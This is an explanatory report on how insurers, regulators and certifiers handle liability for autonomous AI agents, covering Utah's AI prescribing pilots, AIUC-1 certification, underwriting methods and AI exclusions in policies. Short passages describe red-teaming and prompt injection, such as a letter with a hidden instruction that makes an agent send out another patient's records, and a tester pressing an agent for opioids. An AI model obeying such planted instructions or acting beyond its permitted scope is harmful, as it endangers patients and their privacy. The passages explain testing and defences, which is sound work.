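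Suppose a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, tells the agent that his stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The agent renews the drug anyway, and he ends up with an $80,000 hospital bill. If Doctronic's terms held up in court, the company would owe him nothing or perhaps $200, and the insurance policy would be almost worthless to him. A court might well refuse to enforce the terms, but his lawyer would have to win that argument before he could recover more.

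The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected four months after the launch, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed to delete the malpractice clause and to stop the company from using the cap or denying a doctor-patient relationship in claims about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the state's medical board, later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

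Doctronic's insurer had no financial reason to raise the same objection, because a clause that reduces what the customer owes also reduces what the insurer pays. An insurer may press a clinic to prevent injuries, but it can't be expected to protect the patient's right to compensation, so a legislature or regulator has to do that.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board's chairman, the family physician Alan Smith, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. They worried about automatic renewals of drugs that can have side effects or interact with other medicines.

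The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused mainly because the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was approving every renewal. Officials reminded the members that the board is advisory and invited them to help review the data.

This was reasonable grounds for letting the pilot continue that week, but it answered the board's objection poorly, because the pilot is meant to eventually run without that doctor. The state did promise that the agent would have to be shown to be safe in each phase before it moved to the next.

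The Office addressed the clinical worries in more detail in the May memorandum. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding and send any patient who reported them to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need recent blood tests on file and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the Office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Earlier in the memorandum, the Office had defended the list by saying that it left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the Office had evidently come to doubt some of the original choices.

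The Office decided not to require the agent to consult every patient's full medical record. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and such a rule would have excluded many of them. The agent would instead recommend that patients share their records or take a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined both.

A public agency imposed these conditions, though an insurer could have required any of them in return for cover. The agency also weighed the harm to people who go without their medicine because they can't get an appointment. But the Office had an interest of its own, since one of its reasons for keeping access wide was the value of the data that the pilot would produce.

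### Has the agent worked alone yet?

In early July 2026, six months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every refill, according to ABC News. Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Six months is a long time to serve 250 patients, so the company may have been counting patients separately for each category of medicine, or the Office may not have been ready to let it proceed.

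The early results were reassuring but limited. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot. When its doctors disagreed with the agent, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, and the Office had no robust evidence of benefits. In their later presentation, officials said that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another, and that its mistakes generally leaned towards caution.

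The agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 and allows one extension of up to a year. Neither side seems to have announced an extension, or any prescription renewal issued without a doctor's prior approval.

Doctronic's policy is therefore weaker evidence of insurers' willingness to cover autonomous practice than it first appears. As long as a doctor approves each prescription renewal, an injured patient has a familiar claim against the doctor, and the insurer's risk is close to that of covering an ordinary telehealth company. The insurer's response will matter more once the agent works alone. It might then raise the premium, add conditions or decline to renew the policy, and the agreement would not require Doctronic to tell patients that the cover had ended.

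Federal law adds to the insurer's uncertainty. Doctronic regards its agent as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, but some experts believe it is a medical device and needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought clearance. Some American insurers already distinguish between FDA-approved and experimental tools, so the agent's FDA status could affect the cover.

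### Legion and Nolla

Utah's second agreement is with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The agreement excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and all controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must hand the case to a human at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure but sets no pass mark, whereas Legion has to meet one. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the agent passes only if they agree with it more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the agent then needs more than 99% agreement, which allows at most nine disagreements.

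These thresholds should catch an agent that is often wrong. They are less useful against rare, dangerous mistakes, which matter most to a malpractice insurer. If the agent makes one such mistake in every 5,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none would turn up in the 1,250 reviewed requests. The agent would probably pass, and would then make about 20 dangerous mistakes in its next 100,000 renewals. Doctors checking a small monthly sample would find few of them.

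Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI starts new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Utah approved it for acne in October 2026. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla gets less review than Doctronic even though no doctor has chosen the patient's drug beforehand, probably because it can prescribe only from a short list of skin treatments, which can do much less damage than a blood thinner.

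Utah applied what it had learned from Doctronic's terms to its agreement with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also required the company to submit its terms for review before starting. This rule on liability makes any liability insurance Nolla has more useful to patients, because the company can't use its terms to avoid claims that the policy would pay.

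In another respect, Nolla's agreement protects patients less clearly. Doctronic's agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms. The equivalent clause in Nolla's refers to people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters related to the relief the state granted. A patient might therefore find it harder to argue that Nolla was negligent in practising without a licence.

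*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed a fourth pilot in the programme, from August AI, and officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Officials and the companies negotiated the limits for the first three pilots themselves, but with that many applicants, the Office may come to rely more on insurers to judge which companies are safe.

### An eye-screening company that accepted liability

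Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is used in family doctors' practices to analyse photographs of the retina. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months, and no specialist has to check the result. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI to receive FDA authorisation. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinal disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

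Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, said that the company would take responsibility for the system's diagnoses and that it carried malpractice insurance. He limited this responsibility to proper use within the terms of the FDA's authorisation. The company would be responsible if the system missed advanced disease in good photographs of an eligible patient, but the practice would be responsible if its staff photographed the same eye twice.

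The promise made commercial sense because most family doctors can't read a retinal photograph well enough to catch the system's mistakes, and would be reluctant to use it if they had to pay for those mistakes. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and should insure themselves. Doctronic's original terms took the opposite approach, although a patient renewing his own prescription is even less able to spot a mistake than a family doctor.

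The FDA set the clinical limits, authorising the system only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a particular camera. The company then volunteered to bear the liability within those limits. Insurance made this promise more credible, because a young company might not survive several large claims for lost sight without it. A public promise is not a contract, so a practice relying on it should check that its agreement with the company includes it.

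### A law firm whose insurer cannot exclude AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the papers for a small claims court hearing.

The SRA checked the firm's safeguards before giving permission. The system takes no step without the client's approval, and it does not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and to move to sampling later, much as Doctronic's doctors are supposed to do.

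Medical Protection can exclude autonomous AI because the law leaves the terms of a British doctor's cover largely to the indemnity body, but a solicitors' firm must buy a policy that meets the SRA's minimum terms. For a company, these require at least £3 million of cover for each claim, plus defence costs. The policy must cover civil liability from the firm's legal practice, and the insurer may exclude only what the SRA lists, such as most bodily injuries, fines and the firm's own trading debts.

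AI is not on that list of exclusions. If Garfield's system misses a deadline and a client loses the right to recover £8,000, the insurer must treat the claim as if a solicitor had forgotten the date. The list includes cyber incidents, but that exclusion leaves clients' claims covered. If the firm misdescribed its AI on the application form, the insurer cannot cancel the policy retrospectively for that reason and can only seek repayment afterwards from the people responsible.

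The minimum terms let an insurer combine certain related claims and apply the limit once. If a single software fault cost 1,000 clients £5,000 each, the losses would total £5 million, but an insurer that could treat them as one claim would have to pay only the £3 million limit. Clients with unrelated debts would have a good argument that their claims are separate, but the insurer could reply that the claims all came from one act, the faulty update.

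Insurers also remain free to exclude AI from any cover a firm buys above the compulsory amount, to charge more for the compulsory policy, or to refuse to offer one. A firm that can't renew its cover can carry on as usual for 30 days while it looks for another insurer. For the next 60 days it can only finish existing work, and then it must close.

The SRA's rules therefore protect clients from gaps in cover, but they also mean that an insurer cannot cover a firm's solicitors and exclude its AI, as a malpractice insurer could with a clinic. An insurer that distrusts the AI has to charge the whole firm for the risk or turn the firm away.

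## How do underwriters judge and price an AI agent?

Insurers normally price a policy from past claims. Malpractice insurers have decades of claims against doctors but almost none against AI agents that treat patients on their own. Underwriters therefore need other evidence of how often an agent will injure someone and what each injury will cost.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses, two concern the market, and two concern law and public policy. The table applies them to a clinic's AI agent.

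| Criterion | What the insurer needs | The difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | A fault can recur with every similar patient |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One fault could injure patients at many clinics |
| Average loss | A typical claim of moderate, predictable size | Few past claims to average |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Few claims so far |
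| Information | Nearly as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | Only the clinic sees how it runs the agent |
| Premium | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Cover might encourage reckless use |
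| Law | Clear rules on liability | The rules are still changing |

In October 2025 the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In its summary, it named three that generative AI clearly fails: maximum possible loss, average loss and information. It judged five of the other six to be under strain and one to pose little difficulty.

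The Association calls these ratings subjective. They also cover everything from copyright claims to deepfake fraud, so they don't all fit a medical agent. CSIS illustrates how unpredictable the average loss is with examples ranging from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But a missed heart attack does much the same damage whether a doctor or an AI agent misses it, and malpractice insurers know what such claims cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that insurers estimate the cost of many AI incidents from similar human mistakes.

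The information problem applies fully to a medical agent. The Association surveyed 600 business insurance buyers and found that demand for AI cover was strongest among heavy users of AI and firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, though some of these buyers may simply have learned how much a failure costs.

### A premium for a million consultations

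Suppose an agent holds one million consultations a year, and the insurer expects to pay five claims averaging $400,000 (all figures here are invented). The expected loss is $2 million. If 30% of the premium goes to costs and profit, the other 70% has to cover that loss, so the premium is $2 million divided by 0.7, or about $2.86 million, which works out to $2.86 per consultation.

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that also starts with the cost of a claim, its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk that one fault will produce claims from many customers at once. If the insurer takes 20% off because the agent refers every chest pain case to a doctor, the premium falls to $2.29 million. If it then adds 25% for the risk of simultaneous claims, the premium returns to $2.86 million. Each adjustment changes the price by more than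 half a million dollars, although there is little data to support either.

They also want insurers to measure use directly instead of guessing it from revenue or staff numbers. A clinic with ten employees might run 20,000 AI consultations a year or a million, and its expected losses would be fifty times higher in the second case.

The average claim can mislead too. Suppose 98 claims in every 100 cost about $204,000 and the other two cost $10 million each, which still averages $400,000. With five claims a year, the insurer can expect a $10 million claim about once a decade. In the other years it pays about $1 million, half the $2 million it expected, and may wrongly conclude that it is charging too much.

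### What a clean record proves

A developer might apply for cover with a record of 100,000 consultations and no claims. This would be weak evidence that the agent is safer than the insurer assumed. At the assumed rate of five claims per million consultations, the insurer would expect only half a claim, and there would be a 61% chance of seeing none.

Much worse agents could also have a clean record. If an event has not happened in a given number of trials, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). Here that upper limit is 30 claims per million, six times the assumed rate, which would raise the premium from $2.86 million to about $17 million.

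The developer would need 600,000 consultations without a claim to bring that upper limit down to five per million. Even after a full year with exactly five claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, which corresponds to premiums from $0.9 million to $6.7 million.

All of this depends on claims that have already been filed. A new agent's record is clean partly because its patients have not had time to sue, and by the time they do, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, and they expect insurers' models based on past claims to lag behind the technology.

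### What underwriters ask

Underwriters start with an application form. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its job is, whether it works with other agents, and how much a human oversees it. They would also ask who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. Other questions cover incident logs, emergency plans and the ability to restore an earlier version of the system.

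Some answers need interpretation, such as how often staff override the agent. If a clinic's doctors reject 3% of the agent's drafts, somebody is evidently reading them. If they have rejected none of 10,000, the agent may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped looking, and the underwriter has to find out which.

Customers can misunderstand the questions or give false answers, and an annual form is soon out of date, as cyber insurers have found. Many underwriters have not asked about AI at all. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that their answers rested mostly on "views and opinions rather than data". In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing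 autonomous agents. The underwriters may have picked better-than-average customers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Testing an agent before covering it

A test can produce evidence in weeks that would take years to emerge from claims. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent realistic consultations and count its mistakes. In red teaming, they try to make it fail, perhaps by playing a patient who insists for ten messages that he is a doctor and needs opioids. They can also introduce a fault, such as a blood result in the wrong units, and see whether the agent notices. Standard benchmarks compare models on the same questions and are useful for a first look, but an underwriter can learn little from them about one clinic's system.

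Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails and red teaming to estimate how badly. These tests have an advantage over industry-wide claims data because two clinics can build very different agents on the same model. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were similarly capable, but the results varied greatly, apparently because their safeguards differed.

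The insurer still has to estimate how many mistakes will lead to paid claims. Suppose testing suggests 100 dangerous mistakes per million consultations, and one in twenty leads to a paid claim. That gives the five claims per million in the earlier example. If the share is really one in ten, the expected loss doubles to $4 million. Better tests would improve the estimate of the mistake rate, but only experience with real patients can settle what share of mistakes lead to paid claims.

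Mistakes as rare as 100 per million rarely appear in ordinary consultations, so testers focus on difficult cases. This helps them find weaknesses but makes it harder to estimate how often those weaknesses will matter in normal use.

### AIUC-1, step by step

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

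Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company seeking certification chooses which agent, tools and data the certificate will cover. A clinic could certify its appointment-booking agent and leave out the one that diagnoses patients. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to check what it covers.

AIUC then helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology, according to Schellman, the first accredited auditor. After that, AIUC tests the agent for invented answers, data leaks, harmful output and unsafe tool use. It also tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads. The agent has to reach set scores to pass.

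Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that an organisation with AI governance already in place may finish in five to ten weeks.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months, and the auditor returns once a year. One mandatory control, described in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. For a prescribing agent, they might check whether a persistent patient can get it to order a drug not on its list.

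ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support, went through this process. According to ElevenLabs, its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It then obtained insurance for the agents its customers deploy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy covers the agents' actions and comes from "leading insurers", whom ElevenLabs does not name. AIUC offers each customer up to $50 million in cover, according to CSIS. A clinic considering such a policy would have to check that it covers bodily injury, which errors and omissions policies often exclude.

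The 5,835 tests average about 417 per category. By the rule of three, an agent that passed 417 tests of one kind without a failure could still fail up to seven times in every 1,000. AIUC's tests are deliberately harsher than normal use, so the everyday failure rate should be lower, but the tests alone can't show how much lower. An underwriter can use them to identify a bad agent, but not to confirm a rate of five claims per million.

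### When the certifier sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which rated their own paying customers and gave many investments inflated grades before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC profits from each policy it sells, so a strict test could reduce its sales. The company being certified also picks its auditor, and auditors want to be hired again.

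AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself would bear. If other insurers bore most of it, AIUC would still have its reputation to protect, but would lose much less money from certifying a weak agent.

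*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares four AI standards and presents AIUC-1 as the only one that requires an agent to reach set scores. Its lead author, Trout, works for AIUC. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and the co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on the standard's relative merits. The comparison is still useful because it rests on published texts that anyone can check.

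An insurer that tests an agent only to set its own price has less of a conflict of interest, because it pays the claims if the test was too easy. The conflict is more serious when hospitals or patients rely on the certificate, since some of them will bear losses that the policy does not cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer could also refuse a certified company's claim if the company had stopped complying with the standard.

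### After a model update

Suppose AIUC tests the clinic's agent on 1 January and the developer replaces the underlying model on 2 January. The next tests may not come until April. At a million consultations a year, about 250,000 could take place with a version that nobody has tested against the standard. Even if the new model is better on average, it may make mistakes that the old one did not.

Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends testing a system for its particular use and updating the conclusion when appropriate. A stricter insurer could require the clinic to report every model change and pass a short set of tests before patients use the new model. It would have to exempt small fixes, or clinics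 would put off safety updates to avoid the tests.

Live monitoring could shorten the gap. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will get data directly from cloud companies and model developers, much as motor insurers use devices that record how people drive. The data could show which model the clinic is using, whether its safety filters are on, which tools the agent uses, and whether cases that should go to a human do. If referrals of chest pain fell by half the day after an update, the insurer could call the clinic that week. These partnerships are still mostly a proposal, and a clinic would have to share such data without exposing patients' records.

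### Cover that pays when accuracy falls

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Its experts first examine the AI system, and the company sets the price based partly on the system's error rate. Munich Re and the customer then agree on a target for accuracy or errors, and aiSure pays if the system does worse. The policy covers the customer's own financial losses without anyone having to sue first. Carrier Management (2025) reports that aiSure can also cover discrimination lawsuits.

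Suppose a developer promises clinics that its software reads 95% of scans correctly, and the insurer agrees to pay if measured accuracy falls below 94%. Even software that is exactly as good as promised will sometimes score below 94% by chance. This will happen about one time in fifteen if the parties measure 1,000 scans, and nearly one time in four if they measure only 100. The contract therefore has to specify how many scans to check, how often and how to choose them.

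An insurer can calculate those odds from test results without waiting for lawsuits, which probably helps explain why Munich Re could offer this cover so early. But the method works only if someone can find out the right answers. A specialist can reread a scan to check the AI's answer, but if an agent tells a man he has acid reflux and another hospital treats him for a heart attack the next morning, the clinic may never hear about it.

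An overall accuracy figure also counts every error equally. The software could stay 95% accurate while its mistakes changed from false alarms to missed cancers. Patients would be much worse off, but the insurer would owe nothing under the accuracy target.

Armilla began with a similar product. It assesses AI models, and since late 2023 it has sold warranties on their performance, backed by Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. It has since added liability insurance with limits of up to $25 million. The Geneva Association says this insurance covers legal costs, damages and other liabilities when a model underperforms, including when it invents an answer. The liability insurance is closer to what the clinic needs, if it covers injuries to patients.

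### Other insurers' terms

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, so its customers don't need a separate policy. Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers corrupted training data, the use of data without permission and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The addition applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it would not help a clinic that uses another company's model.

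Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026 with Gallagher Re and MIT, sells to medium and large businesses that use generative AI. The policy covers lawsuits on a claims-made basis, so a clinic would have to keep renewing it or buy tail cover. By contrast, aiSure can pay as soon as measurements show that a system has missed its target.

CSIS says the highest limits on specialist AI products are $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $25 million limit would fully pay 62 claims of $400,000 but only two of $10 million. A large clinic would probably need additional cover above that limit.

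### Do the checks predict claims?

Nobody seems to have published evidence that certified agents produce fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers don't yet know which controls reduce losses or which tests best predict losses. They expect insurers to learn this from the first years of auditing.

There is some evidence that AI is becoming safer per use. AIUC compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use multiplied by about four and a half, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. The paper calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents appear to be getting more serious. Even a general improvement would not show that an underwriter's checks can tell a safe clinic from a dangerous one.

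An insurer could test whether certification reduces claims by comparing certified and uncertified clinics. Suppose certification halves the claim rate, from 5 per million consultations to 2.5. The insurer would need about 9.4 million consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20,000 consultations per clinic per year, that means observing about 470 certified and 470 uncertified clinics for a year. Even then, certification might explain only part of the difference, because more careful clinics may have been more likely to seek it.

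Insurers could learn faster by counting dangerous mistakes, which are more common than claims. If certification cut such mistakes from 100 to 50 per million consultations, the same comparison would need only about 470,000 consultations in each group. Doctors would have to review enough consultations to find the mistakes, and clinics would have to report them to an insurer that might then raise their premiums. A shared, anonymous database of incidents, which Trout and colleagues recommend, would make clinics more willing to report.

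Until such evidence exists, a discount for certification is an informed guess. The guess is reasonable for controls with an obvious mechanism, such as referring patients with chest pain to a doctor. A large discount for having a written policy on AI use is harder to justify, because a clinic can adopt such a policy without changing any patient's care.

### Limits on what the agent can do

An insurer can worry less about predicting an agent's mistakes if it limits what the agent can do. The Geneva Association lists restrictions on use among the terms insurers may require.

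Trout and colleagues expect a competent AI manager to know the "rule of two", a safeguard that allows an agent at most two of three abilities: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. A clinic's agent that reads patients' messages, opens their records and sends prescriptions has all three. Somebody could hide an instruction in an uploaded letter and trick the agent into sending out another patient's records. If the insurer enforced the rule, the agent could draft a prescription, but a doctor would have to send it. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent most agents from treating patients alone.

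Restricting the agent's tools is a milder condition. Doctronic's agent in Utah may renew only the drugs on an agreed list. An insurer could require the ordering software to reject any request from the agent for another drug. The insurer could test this restriction in an afternoon, and it would still work after a model update.

Spending caps suit agents that buy things. If a purchasing agent can spend no more than $5,000 a day, the most it can waste over an unattended weekend is $10,000. The same cap would do little to limit losses in medicine, where a $4 packet of the wrong tablets can cause a $2 million injury. A cap on the number of prescriptions would be more useful. If the agent had to stop after 50 prescriptions for the same drug in an hour until someone reviewed them, a single fault could affect fewer patients.

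Approval steps cost more because they take a person's time. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends a minute checking each consultation, each check costs $2.50. Even if the checks halved claims, they would cut the $2.86 premium by only about $1.43, so the clinic would not add them to save money on insurance. But suppose that a tenth of consultations, such as those involving chest pain or a new drug, produce 60% of the claims. Checking only those would cost 25 cents per consultation, averaged across all consultations, and would save about 86 cents if it halved the claims they produce. A discount could persuade the clinic to check the risky tenth, but an insurer that wanted a doctor to check every consultation would probably have to make it a condition of cover.

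## Why are insurers excluding AI, and what does an exclusion stop?

An insurer that can't price AI can leave its policies unchanged and accept the risk, or it can exclude AI. Until recently, nearly all insurers left their policies unchanged. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this gave general liability, professional and cyber policies silent cover for AI, meaning cover that a policy neither states nor excludes. Since 2025, many American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI.

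### From silence to exclusion

Insurers had a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary property and liability policies covered data breaches that nobody had priced. Some of that silent cover remained for years. In July 2019 the Lloyd's of London market ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow. American insurers have begun to rewrite their policies for AI without waiting for such an order.

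Insurers have reasons to worry about AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". AI can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass thousands of faulty products before anyone noticed.

The number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. The starting number must have been small, since few businesses used generative AI in 2021. Most of the cases so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Insurers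 can't learn much from them about agents that treat patients.

Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, argues in the same article that exclusions keep insurers in the market. Without them, he says, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". An insurer worried about a hotel's chatbot can exclude claims over the chatbot and still cover claims from guests who slip in the lobby. The hotel is better off than with no policy, but it may pay the same premium for less cover.

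### What the ISO endorsements remove

The standard exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wording for much of the American market. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach them to commercial general liability policies as endorsements, which are pages that change a policy's terms. These policies cover a business when it injures someone, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation.

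The broadest endorsement, CG 40 47, removes all of these if they arise out of generative AI. If the hotel's chatbot tells a guest that a drained pool is open and he dives in, the hotel has no cover for his injuries. CG 40 48 removes only "personal and advertising injury", so the hotel would still have cover for the diver's injuries. It would lose cover for a claim that the chatbot falsely told customers a rival hotel had bedbugs. CG 35 08 changes a separate form of cover for products and completed work, which a builder might need if an AI tool undersized a beam and it collapsed after the job was finished.

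Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes CG 40 47, which defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses". A medical agent built on a language model clearly meets this definition. A system that only sorts retinal photographs into "refer" and "retest" doesn't write anything, but an insurer could argue that its answer is a response.

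These endorsements matter less to professionals than the publicity suggests, because they don't change malpractice or errors and omissions policies, which cover claims over a missed heart attack or bad tax advice. General liability policies often exclude professional services anyway, and they don't normally cover claims from clients who have only lost money. An exclusion in a doctor's or accountant's professional policy would matter more.

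### W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written an AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies, for directors and officers (D&O) policies, which protect a company's leaders against lawsuits, and for fiduciary policies, which protect people who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, under which the insurer will not pay for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the "actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity".

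The last phrase means that the exclusion can apply even if the policyholder did not use AI. A further clause applies when the policyholder fails to notice that somebody else used it, so an auditor who accepts a supplier's fake invoice could lose her cover because the forger used an image generator. Another clause excludes liability for a chatbot's promises, so a business in Air Canada's position would have to pay a claim like Moffatt's itself.

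Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably cover a bank's fraud filter. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, by lawyers who take the policyholder's side, points out that companies have used such systems for years.

### How many exclusions are in use?

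An insurer with permission to exclude AI may not use it, and one that adds an exclusion to a policy may never refuse a claim under it. Good figures exist only for permissions, not for how often insurers add exclusions or refuse claims under them.

American insurers file new exclusions with state regulators. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 of these were already in force.

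Those are records for individual states, so one insurer that files the same form in 40 states adds 40 to the count. "In force" means the insurer is allowed to use the form. This evidence does not fully support the title of a later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

Nobody seems to have counted the policies that contain an exclusion. Lam did not know in July how many insurers had adopted ISO's exclusion. AIG has permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a very broad exclusion from an actual policy, so some insurers are using them. The broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from silence on AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reported in September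 that most insurers were still silent, which is hard to reconcile with Willis's finding.

There is no published count of refused claims either, and McMullin said in July that no leading court case had yet tested the exclusions. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, but that doesn't show whether insurers paid. It is too early to be reassured by the lack of known refusals, because a policy renewed in December 2025 could run for a year without the new wording, and claims often arrive long after the mistake.

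### One wrong tax return, two clauses

Suppose an accountant's AI agent prepares a company's tax return and fails to claim a relief worth $200,000. The accountant skims the 40-page return in three minutes and approves it, and the agent files it. By the time anyone notices the omission, the deadline for claiming the relief has passed, and the company sues the accountant for $200,000.

A narrow exclusion might apply only to a loss "caused by a filing that an AI system made without a professional's approval" (an invented example). She approved the return, so her insurer should pay. The insurer could argue that skimming the return for three minutes didn't count as approval, but the clause doesn't specify how carefully she has to read it, and courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

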